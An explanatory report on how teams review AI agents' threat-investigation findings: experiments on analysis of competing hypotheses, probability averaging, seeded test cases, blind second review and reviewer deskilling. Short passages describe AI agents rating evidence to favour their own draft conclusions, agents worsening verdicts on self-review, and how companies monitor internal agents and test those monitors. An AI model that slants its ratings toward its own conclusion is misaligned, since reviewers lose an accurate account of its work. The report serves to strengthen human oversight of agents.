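Dhami and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with working analysts. They randomly split 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two equal groups. The organisation's own trainers taught one group ACH in a half-day session, and the other group used whatever method they liked. Everyone had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which had a 46% probability based on those figures, assuming the characteristics were independent.

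| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 that could be checked |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH clearly changed how the analysts worked, but about two-thirds of each group chose the wrong tribe. The research team separately analysed the probabilities that the analysts gave for each tribe. These were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, while random guesses would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from ACH reducing the error by about 2 points to increasing it by about 11, so a large benefit on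 this task is unlikely.

Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But the ACH users with the best ratings were hardly more accurate than the rest. They could identify the important evidence and still combine it badly, which suggests that the matrix is better for deciding what to check than for reaching a verdict.

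The tribes task gave people exact figures, which investigators seldom have. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence. It gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six invented graffiti cases in which a suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check with a conclusion such as "likely", and two informants rated for reliability. The cases had no right answers, so the study tested whether people's judgments were consistent with one another.

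ACH didn't help on any of the tests. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped. ACH users' answers to the two versions differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant whose claim was as likely to be false as true still had about a third as much effect on their ratings as a perfectly reliable one. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group, so ACH may not have caused the mistake.

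They also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. An investigator who did this with office hours and public holidays would count the same evidence twice.

### Does it reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues reported the first direct test in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), which the team republished in 2008 with Lehner as first author. The 24 participants were all employees of a research company, and 12 had worked as intelligence analysts. They received 60 items of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among three possible causes.

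People tended to rate new evidence in favour of what they already believed. The correlation between their confidence after one round and their ratings in the next was 0.28 with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 0.36 without it, too small a difference to mean much. ACH seemed to reduce this bias in people who had never been analysts, for whom the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. It made no significant difference for experienced analysts. The result for beginners rests on seven people who used ACH and five who didn't, and the calculation counts each person nine times. It therefore supports running another experiment more than training beginners in ACH.

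A later, larger test found no bias for ACH to reduce. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some learned about ACH and the rest about biases in general. They could ask 6 of 24 questions, of which 12 would produce incriminating information and 12 exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions. Law students may be unusually alert to the presumption of innocence, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

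Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. This failure is more relevant than the law students', because Whitesmith used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to UK analysts.

The layout of the matrix may even work against its purpose. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the first, 161 staff and students at a UK university chose between two explanations. Some saw the usual ACH matrix, some saw the same matrix with the explanations in rows instead of columns, and some read the evidence as text. Each person's choice was meant to indicate whether they had considered only supporting evidence. People who saw the explanations in rows were the least likely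 to have done this, and the usual matrix had no clear advantage over plain text. Participants received finished ratings instead of making their own, so the study tested the layout and not the whole technique, but the layout is easy to change.

The second study in the same paper raises doubts about how common the bias is among professionals. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without ACH training, 66% weighed evidence both for and against each explanation. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as analysts using ACH are meant to. Those who weighed both kinds were also the most likely to change their answer when the credibility of the sources changed.

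### Did the experiments test ACH as Heuer taught it?

Supporters of ACH can point to one experiment, published in 2000 by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that Folker found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal methods. Cheikes and colleagues described the same results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

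Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, although parts of it might help. The review advises intelligence agencies not to require ACH. Mandel worked on several of the experiments, so the review isn't fully independent of them. But ACH didn't help the law students or Whitesmith's participants either, and other researchers ran those studies.

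The results are fairly consistent on accuracy but conflict on bias. It is less clear how far they apply to ACH as Heuer described it.

| Experiment | Participants | Training in ACH | Explanations to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheikes and colleagues | 24 company employees | Tutorial by email | Three, from the researchers |
| Dhami and colleagues (2019) | 50 UK analysts | Half a day with the organisation's trainers | Four, from the researchers |
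| Karvetski and Mandel | 227 graduates | One slide, then instructions at each step | Two, from the researchers |

Even the trained analysts didn't follow the technique closely. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence when they chose a tribe, and 19 added up evidence on both sides. They had some reason to, because ignoring supporting evidence loses information. Organisations also change the rules. According to Dhami and colleagues, the version in a UK Ministry of Defence handbook has analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each explanation and then add up the scores. An analyst who followed it would be counting supporting evidence while believing they were using ACH.

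A bigger gap is that in the studies in the table, the researchers supplied the explanations. In a real investigation, the reviewer may never think of the right one, which the technique's first step is meant to prevent. Dhami and colleagues mention two small studies of 27 junior engineers, in which those who used ACH didn't consistently come up with more explanations than those who used other techniques. This is weak evidence either way. Real evidence is also messier than the evidence in these experiments, but that doesn't obviously make the technique work better.

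ACH's defenders also reply that the matrix leaves a record. Heuer wrote that colleagues who disagree with a conclusion can use the matrix to find where they disagree. For the phishing page, one reviewer might give item 6 a −2 for the tester and another a 0, and they could settle the difference by looking up who owns the companies.

The experiment with the UK analysts partly supports this. The researchers could compare the conclusion with the working for all 25 people who used ACH, but for only 16 of the 25 who didn't. However, nine of the ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the ratings consistently. So a matrix gives a second reviewer something specific to question, but it isn't a reliable account of how someone reached a decision.

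### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Two simple calculations made the UK analysts' judgments more accurate. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it. When the research team adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points, and averaging those of just three analysts gave most of that improvement.

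Reviewers can make the correction by dividing each probability by the total. In the phishing case, suppose reviewer A assigns the three explanations probabilities of 60%, 45% and 20%, which add up to 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 48%, 36% and 16%. The table shows the same calculation for two more reviewers and the average of the results.

| | Criminal | Authorised tester | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
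| Reviewer A: 60, 45 and 20 (total 125) | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Reviewer B: 40, 40 and 20 (total 100) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Reviewer C: 90, 30 and 30 (total 150) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 49% | 32% | 19% |

On the ICD 203 scale, reviewer C's original 90% would be "very likely", but the average is a "roughly even chance". A company that heard only from reviewer C might refer the user to the police, while one that saw the average would probably look for more records first.

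The research team mainly used a slightly different correction, which subtracts the same amount from each figure. Dividing by the total did a little better in this experiment, with an average error of 13 points.

Some of the improvement was mechanical. Random numbers also came closer to the right answer after the same treatment, because random guesses for four tribes add up to about 200% on average. But averaging helped the analysts rank the tribes correctly and did not improve the ranking of random numbers, so the analysts' judgments must have contained some real information. These results all come from one problem with one set of correct probabilities, and the size of the benefit could be quite different for threat investigations.

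Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgments. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people judged the same problem before and after using the technique. Their averaged judgments were more accurate before they used it, and the difference grew with the size of the group.

Neither calculation can make up for a missing explanation. If the user is really a journalist testing the chatbot's safeguards, the three figures will still add up to 100% and all of them will be wrong. Reviewers should add "something else" to the list and give it a probability. They should also write down their figures before discussing the case, so that the average combines independent judgments rather than repeating one person's opinion.

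### Key assumptions, devil's advocates and premortems

Analysts also use several shorter techniques. In a key assumptions check, they list what they are taking for granted and ask whether the conclusion would still hold without it. A colleague acting as devil's advocate argues against the conclusion. In a premortem, a team imagines that its finding was wrong and works out how that could have happened.

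Heuer recommends the first of these in another chapter. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* tells analysts to ask whether different assumptions would lead to different conclusions. This advice comes from experience, not an experiment, but following it takes little time. In the phishing case, item 6 counts heavily against the tester only if testers work for one client at a time, and item 4 counts against the criminal only if nobody stole the security firm's card. A reviewer could check both assumptions with a few emails.

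The evidence for the other two techniques is mostly indirect. Both make people imagine that they are wrong, and psychologists have tested simpler versions of that instruction. Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe a 1984 experiment in which people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence if they first imagined how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. People also search less for evidence that supports their view if they are shown conflicting evidence before they start. In 2007, Williams and Mandel found that people's probability estimates were more accurate when the question spelled out the alternative. Asking "How likely is it that this user is a criminal rather than not a criminal?" may therefore work better than asking "How likely is it that this user is a criminal?"

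These are good reasons to ask every reviewer how the finding could be wrong, but they don't show that it is worth assigning a second person to argue the opposite. A devil's advocate who doesn't believe the argument may raise only objections that are easy to answer, while a colleague who judged the case separately and disagrees will have real ones. An hour of a second person's time is probably better used for a separate judgment, since the team can average it with the first.

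Training may also help. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single session with an interactive video game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. Unlike most written guidance, the game showed players their mistakes and let them practise.

### When an AI agent fills in the matrix

An agent can compare seventy items of evidence with ten explanations in a minute or two, while a person might need an hour to compare seven items with three. Agents have therefore removed almost all of the labour that made ACH impractical for routine cases.

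Language models are also fairly good at the first step, proposing explanations, which most experiments on people skipped. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields including computer failures and accident investigations, built from experts' reports with the conclusions removed. The models had to propose explanations worth investigating, and another model compared their answers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above a reference set of explanations drawn from the original reports, and newer models may well do better.

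The judge's rankings agreed strongly with those of human experts, but it rated only whether the explanations were well grounded, distinct and useful, not whether they were true. An investigator who opens a case because of an interesting but false explanation still wastes hours on it.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the models written instructions for structured techniques, including ACH and assumptions checks. The effects were mixed and depended on the model. Adding "use ACH" to an agent's instructions may therefore not improve its findings, so a team should test it on old cases first.

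The scoring formula can overrate explanations that an agent invents. Suppose the agent adds a fourth column to the matrix for an employee of the security firm who sells attacks on the side. This explains the firm's card, the anonymous channel, the 40 companies and the user's skill, so it scores 0, the best possible total, and beats the −1 for the criminal explanation. It might be right, but the agent proposed it after reading the evidence, so a perfect fit is unsurprising. Before taking it seriously, the reviewer should ask the agent what record would contradict it and then look for that record. For example, a contract between the firm and a client that covers these companies would contradict it.

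Double counting also distorts the totals. If the agent listed the name on the security firm's card, the billing address and the invoice as separate items, the criminal's total would fall from −1 to −3 and tie with the tester's. A reviewer could easily miss this in a matrix with seventy rows.

The agent's ratings may also favour the answer it reached first. An agent that has already written "criminal" in its draft could rate the security firm's card as 0 for the criminal, reasoning that criminals steal cards, and never consider innocent reasons for the 300 addresses. Each rating would look reasonable on its own. No published experiment seems to have measured how often this happens when an AI fills in an ACH matrix. There is reason to suspect it, since agents that reviewed their own verdicts on security alerts changed more correct verdicts to wrong ones than they corrected.

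A team could use its own cases to measure whether an agent's ratings favour the agent's own conclusion. One agent would write the finding and fill in the matrix. A second would get the records and the list of explanations, in random order and without the draft, and rate the same cells. If the first agent's ratings regularly favoured its conclusion more than the second agent's did, the team would know not to rely on the first agent's ratings.

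*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that leaves the decision with the person. A language model extracts claims and evidence from documents and rates whether each item supports or undermines a claim. A person can override any rating, and the model's suggested changes to the argument take effect only if the person accepts them. The system also records the "warrant", the often unstated rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For the 300 addresses, the warrant would be that testers attack one client at a time. Writing it down lets the reviewer check the assumption behind a −2.

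Vink and colleagues tried the system with only four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and didn't measure whether it made their conclusions more accurate. The experts usefully distinguished the role evidence plays in an argument from how far they trusted it, which depended on things such as its source and age. An agent's matrix with only one number in each cell doesn't separate the two.

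### Which techniques are worth a reviewer's time

A reviewer with five minutes should name the most plausible innocent explanation and open the record most likely to show whether that explanation or the agent's conclusion is right. For the phishing account, the reviewer should check the 300 addresses and ignore the alarming requests that led to the flag.

When a reviewer has half an hour, it makes sense to list two or three explanations in rows and include only the evidence that distinguishes them. The agent can suggest explanations and draft the ratings, but the reviewer should write down at least one explanation before seeing the agent's list. The reviewer can then spend most of the time on the one or two pieces of evidence that matter most and the assumptions behind them. The reviewer doesn't need to add up the ratings, because no experiment has shown that the totals improve decisions.

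For a police referral or a public accusation, extra time is best spent having two or three people judge the case separately and put a probability on each explanation, then correcting and averaging their figures. If the figures are far apart, they should find out why before anyone acts on the average. A full matrix is worth keeping in these cases because someone may later challenge the decision and ask what the company considered. Heuer thought practised analysts could skip the full eight steps except on highly controversial issues, and the experiments don't support using them more often than that.

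## Measuring whether reviewers still catch errors

Reviewers with good techniques and enough time can still stop noticing mistakes, and the figures a company already collects may not show it. If reviewers override 2% of an agent's findings, for example, the agent may have made few mistakes, or the reviewers may have approved almost everything whether or not it was correct.

| In 1,000 findings | Accurate agent, careful reviewers | Inaccurate agent, inattentive reviewers |
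|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong findings rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong findings approved | 0 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

The override rate equals *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is again the chance that a finding is wrong, *c* is the chance that a reviewer notices the error, and *f* is the share of correct findings that reviewers reject. These three unknowns can't be worked out from the override rate alone. A count of approvals is no more informative, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a recorded human review may be little evidence that an organisation could have detected a problem.

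The override rate becomes more useful once a team has measured the agent's error rate some other way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't necessarily good either. Reviewers might be rejecting correct findings.

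Reviewers' own assessments are not enough to show whether they still catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer, placed in the review queue to test whether the reviewer gets it right. Bono's trial of the phishing agent used planted errors this way, and a team can also use them in its daily work.

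Someone outside the review team plants a mistake in a copy of an old case whose answer is settled. In the bridge case, for example, they could change message 713 so that the staff rota belongs to another firm, while the finding still names Quillmere. The case then goes through the normal queue, and the software blocks any ban or referral that results. Some of the test cases should have correct findings, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

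Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 80%, but 50 cases is a small sample. If *x* is the share caught, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the plausible range:

(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors (*x* = 0.8, *n* = 50), the range is about 67% to 89%, so they might be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. The range for an individual is much wider. A reviewer who catches three of five planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%, so a team shouldn't discipline anyone over that result.

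Detecting a change also takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of errors reviewers catch has fallen from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 290 planted errors before the fall and another 290 after it. In the invented week of 1,000 findings, people read 420. If planted errors equal 5% of that number, the team gets 21 a week and needs about 14 weeks to collect each set of 290.

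The overall catch rate can hide a weakness on one type of error. If reviewers caught 29 of 30 false citations but only 11 of 20 cases in which the agent had left out contrary evidence, their overall rate would still be 80%, even though they missed nearly half of the omissions. A team should report each type of error separately and keep the mix of types the same from month to month.

### What airports and laboratories have learned

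Many airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they spotted it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

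The airports do this partly because people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage task in which people missed about four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. In a simulated email job, attacks also succeeded more often when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. Wrong findings from a good agent are rare too, so reviewers probably have a similar problem, although reading a finding isn't the same as searching an image.

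Planting extra targets makes people more willing to report one, but doesn't necessarily make them better at telling targets from harmless items. Chen and Howe had volunteers search noisy images for a faint letter or a blurred disc standing in for a tumour. In one condition, 4% of the images contained a target and two people checked each image. In the other, one person checked each image, and planted targets raised the share to 44%. In the disc experiment, which was the more realistic, people found more of the real targets when planted ones were included, but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe concluded that planting targets was unlikely to improve on having two people check each image.

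*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later field experiment that found the same trade-off in paid work. The researchers had 290 people on a medical labelling app look for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images came with feedback, and the researchers varied how many of those showed cancer. Among the other images, which people were there to label, 20% showed cancer in every group. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancer, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

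Planting many errors changes the behaviour a review team is trying to measure. If 2% of real findings are wrong and planting raises the share to 30%, the team learns how suspicious reviewers are at 30%. It is better to plant few errors in the daily queue and give reviewers separate practice sessions with frequent errors and immediate feedback. If missed operations are much more harmful than false alarms, the team may still want to make reviewers more suspicious, but it should do so deliberately.

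### Whether reviewers recognise the planted cases

A test also overstates performance if people know which cases are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, disguised its tests as real cases. Its quality staff invented suspects, copied the police's packaging and submitted the cases under real officers' names. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these test cases. In 40 of them, analysts knew they were taking part in a blind check. They identified 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%.

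Analysts recognized tests by small details. The handwriting was neater than police officers' usually is, and the fingerprints on one crowbar were in places where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for identifying a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess, then used their reasons to improve the next batch. The reward probably made analysts more alert to tests, but without it some might not have reported the tests they noticed.

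All 901 results were satisfactory, which is reassuring, but some tests had lenient pass criteria. If a fingerprint didn't develop, for instance, an analyst passed by using the right sequence of techniques. Hundl and colleagues suggest having at least two full-time staff to run the programme.

Airport images are less convincing. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged 34% unrealistic, often because a weapon lay where no attacker would put it. The airport's screeners had caught 88% of the planted items, which probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Results from different tests at different airports can't be compared directly, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on 88% as an estimate of how many real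 threats screeners catch.

Even so, screeners who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. Seeded cases may therefore be better for comparing reviewers, or the same reviewers over time, than for measuring exactly how many real errors get through. Planted errors in a threat finding could look artificial, such as a name changed in one record but not in the rest of the file. Real mistakes that the agent made in old cases are probably the best source of errors to plant.

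AI companies have published very little on whether human reviewers still catch errors. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examined how such companies monitor their internal AI agents. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test the AI monitors, but they know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers who come after them. However, in *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that human review is meaningful.

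### Blind second review

Seeded cases contain only the errors that someone thought to plant, while blind second review uses real cases. A second person gets the records without the agent's conclusion or the first reviewer's, reaches a verdict, and then compares it with the first reviewer's verdict.

In 40 firearms cases, the Houston laboratory hid the first examiner's notes from the examiner checking the work, who would usually have seen them. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of those cases, and each time they agreed after discussing the evidence. Those differences might never have come to light if the second examiner had seen the notes, although the discussions don't prove which examiner was right at the start.

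If two reviewers independently list the errors in the same batch, a team can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 16 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 16, or 75%. If the second reviewer found 75% of all the errors, there were 15 / 0.75 = 20 in total. The two found 19 between them, so they probably missed one.

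That estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when errors are rare. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed. In an experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student did on average, because most voters were wrong in the same direction. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a finding is right, particularly if both relied on the same incomplete file.

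### Reinvestigating a random sample

The most thorough measure is to reopen a random sample of finished cases and investigate them again from the raw records. The investigator runs new searches and doesn't see the old finding until the end. This can uncover mistakes that the agent and the reviewer both made, including evidence that neither looked for. METR and Redwood's investigators similarly drew random messages to test how much of the attack their transcripts covered.

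Human review matters most for cases that the agent closed as harmless, because nobody else is likely to look at them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, compared reviewing only the cases an AI flagged with also keeping ordinary review of unflagged cases. The results of the combined plan depended less on how many errors the AI detected, because people could still find the ones it missed.

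Suppose a team closes 10,000 cases, reinvestigates 300 at random and finds no missed operations. The team can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%, so the 10,000 cases could still include about 100 missed operations. If 1% of the closed cases were misses, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

As a quick rule, if a sample of *n* cases contains no misses, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

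| Random sample with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Misses possible in 10,000 cases | Work at two hours a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300 | 200 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 | 600 hours |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 30 | 2,000 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 | 6,000 hours |

These limits hold only if the second investigation catches every miss. If it catches only 80%, the limit for 300 cases rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

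An upper limit of 1% may be fine for spam but not for planned violence, and a team with 200 hours a week can't spend 30 weeks on one sample. For rare and serious harms, the team should also take a targeted sample from the cases where a miss is most likely or would do the most damage. Suppose the 10,000 closed cases contain 20 misses, and 15 of them are among 500 cases in which the agent's searches returned nothing. A random sample of 300 closed cases would contain 0.6 misses on average, and none more than half the time. A sample of 300 from those 500 cases would contain about nine.

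The targeted sample finds more mistakes, but it can't show how common they are in other cases. If the team applied the sample's 3% miss rate to all 10,000 cases, it would estimate 300 misses instead of 20. The targeted sample also relies on the team's guess about where the agent fails, so the team should keep checking a smaller random sample too.

### Outcomes known later

Some mistakes come to light after the company has acted, such as when a banned user wins an appeal, a social media platform identifies an operation that the company had cleared, or a newspaper prints a correction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes keeping a record of defects in AI-generated research work. The record would show whether a person reviewed the work, how much AI helped with the review, how serious each defect was, and whether it surfaced during review, afterwards or in use. A threat team could keep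 the same record for its findings.

Partners' findings are especially useful for estimating misses. If a platform independently identifies 40 accounts as part of an operation, and the company had reviewed all 40 and closed six as harmless, the company missed 15% of them. This figure covers only operations the platform could see, and it is not useful if the platform started from the company's own list.

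Appeals can't show how many bans were wrong. Last week's bans have also had little time to be overturned on appeal, so a team should compare bans at the same age, such as six months. It should also ask whether the reviewer could have found the mistake at the time. If the record that revealed it didn't exist until later, the company still needs to correct the finding, but the reviewer didn't overlook anything.

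### Loss of skill

Reviewers might also become worse at investigating if agents do most of the investigating for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

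This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. Osmani also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

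The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they had AI and 30.0% after the removal. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

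Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps people search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover when they no longer have it. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a small lasting loss, because it used a different measure and some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still counted only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill in medicine.

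No published study appears to have measured whether security or intelligence analysts lose skill after long use of AI agents. There is little research on oversight in general outside the laboratory, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. The risk is plausible, especially for new staff who have never investigated a case without an agent, but nobody knows how large it is.

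Measuring whether reviewers still catch errors takes little effort. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without AI and a regular test of how many planted faults people catch unaided. Each reviewer might investigate one old case a month from the raw records, without an agent. The team should start before it introduces a new agent so that it has a baseline.

### Warning signs and when to slow the intake

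Catch rates take weeks to measure, so a team also needs signs it can check every day. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, which the team should test before blaming anyone.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend less time on the cases they approve | The cases are simpler, or the records open faster | Compare similar cases and plant errors among the types that reviewers approve fastest |
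| The catch rate on planted errors falls | Chance, or harder errors | Repeat the test with the same mix, and run a practice session with feedback |
| First judgments often differ from the agent's, but final ones almost never do | The agent found good records | Check that reviewers named the record that changed their minds, and send a sample to a second reviewer |
| The override rate falls well below the agent's measured error rate | The agent has improved | Measure its error rate again on a fresh random sample |
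| Cases wait longer for review | A temporary surge | Postpone the least harmful cases and find out what caused the surge |

The time reviewers spend on cases they approve matters more than their average across all cases. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. A compulsory timer may not help, because a reviewer can wait for it to run out without opening another record. Chen and Howe cite research in which forcing people to search for longer didn't reduce misses in a difficult task.

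When agents send more cases than people can handle, either the cases wait longer or reviewers spend less time on each one. Pistillo and colleagues suggest treating longer waits as an alarm. They report that Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review around 50 of them after automated filtering. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 cases from a single incident would take nearly two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

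The number of wrong actions that get past review each week is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of actions proposed that week, *p* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch. If agents propose 120 bans a week, 10% are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 2.4 wrongful bans go through. If the catch rate falls to 50%, about 6 do. To get back to 2.4 without improving the agent or the review, the team would have to cut the proposals to 48.

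The team should set its limits before it is under pressure. The following are reasonable starting points, but they are judgments and no experiment has tested them:

- If reviewers can't give serious cases the planned minimum time for two weeks in a row, agents stop sending new low-priority cases until the backlog clears.
- If the usual catch rate is 80% and reviewers catch 34 or fewer of the next 50 comparable planted errors, the team halves the intake for that type of case while it investigates. A result that low would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the true rate were still 80%.
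- If a planted error gets through both reviewers of a police referral, referrals that aren't urgent stop until the team knows why.

Slowing the intake also does harm, because some of the accounts waiting for review belong to real operations. The company can temporarily restrict the waiting accounts and still report urgent threats to life immediately. Detection can also continue if the agents hold less urgent findings until someone has time to read them properly.
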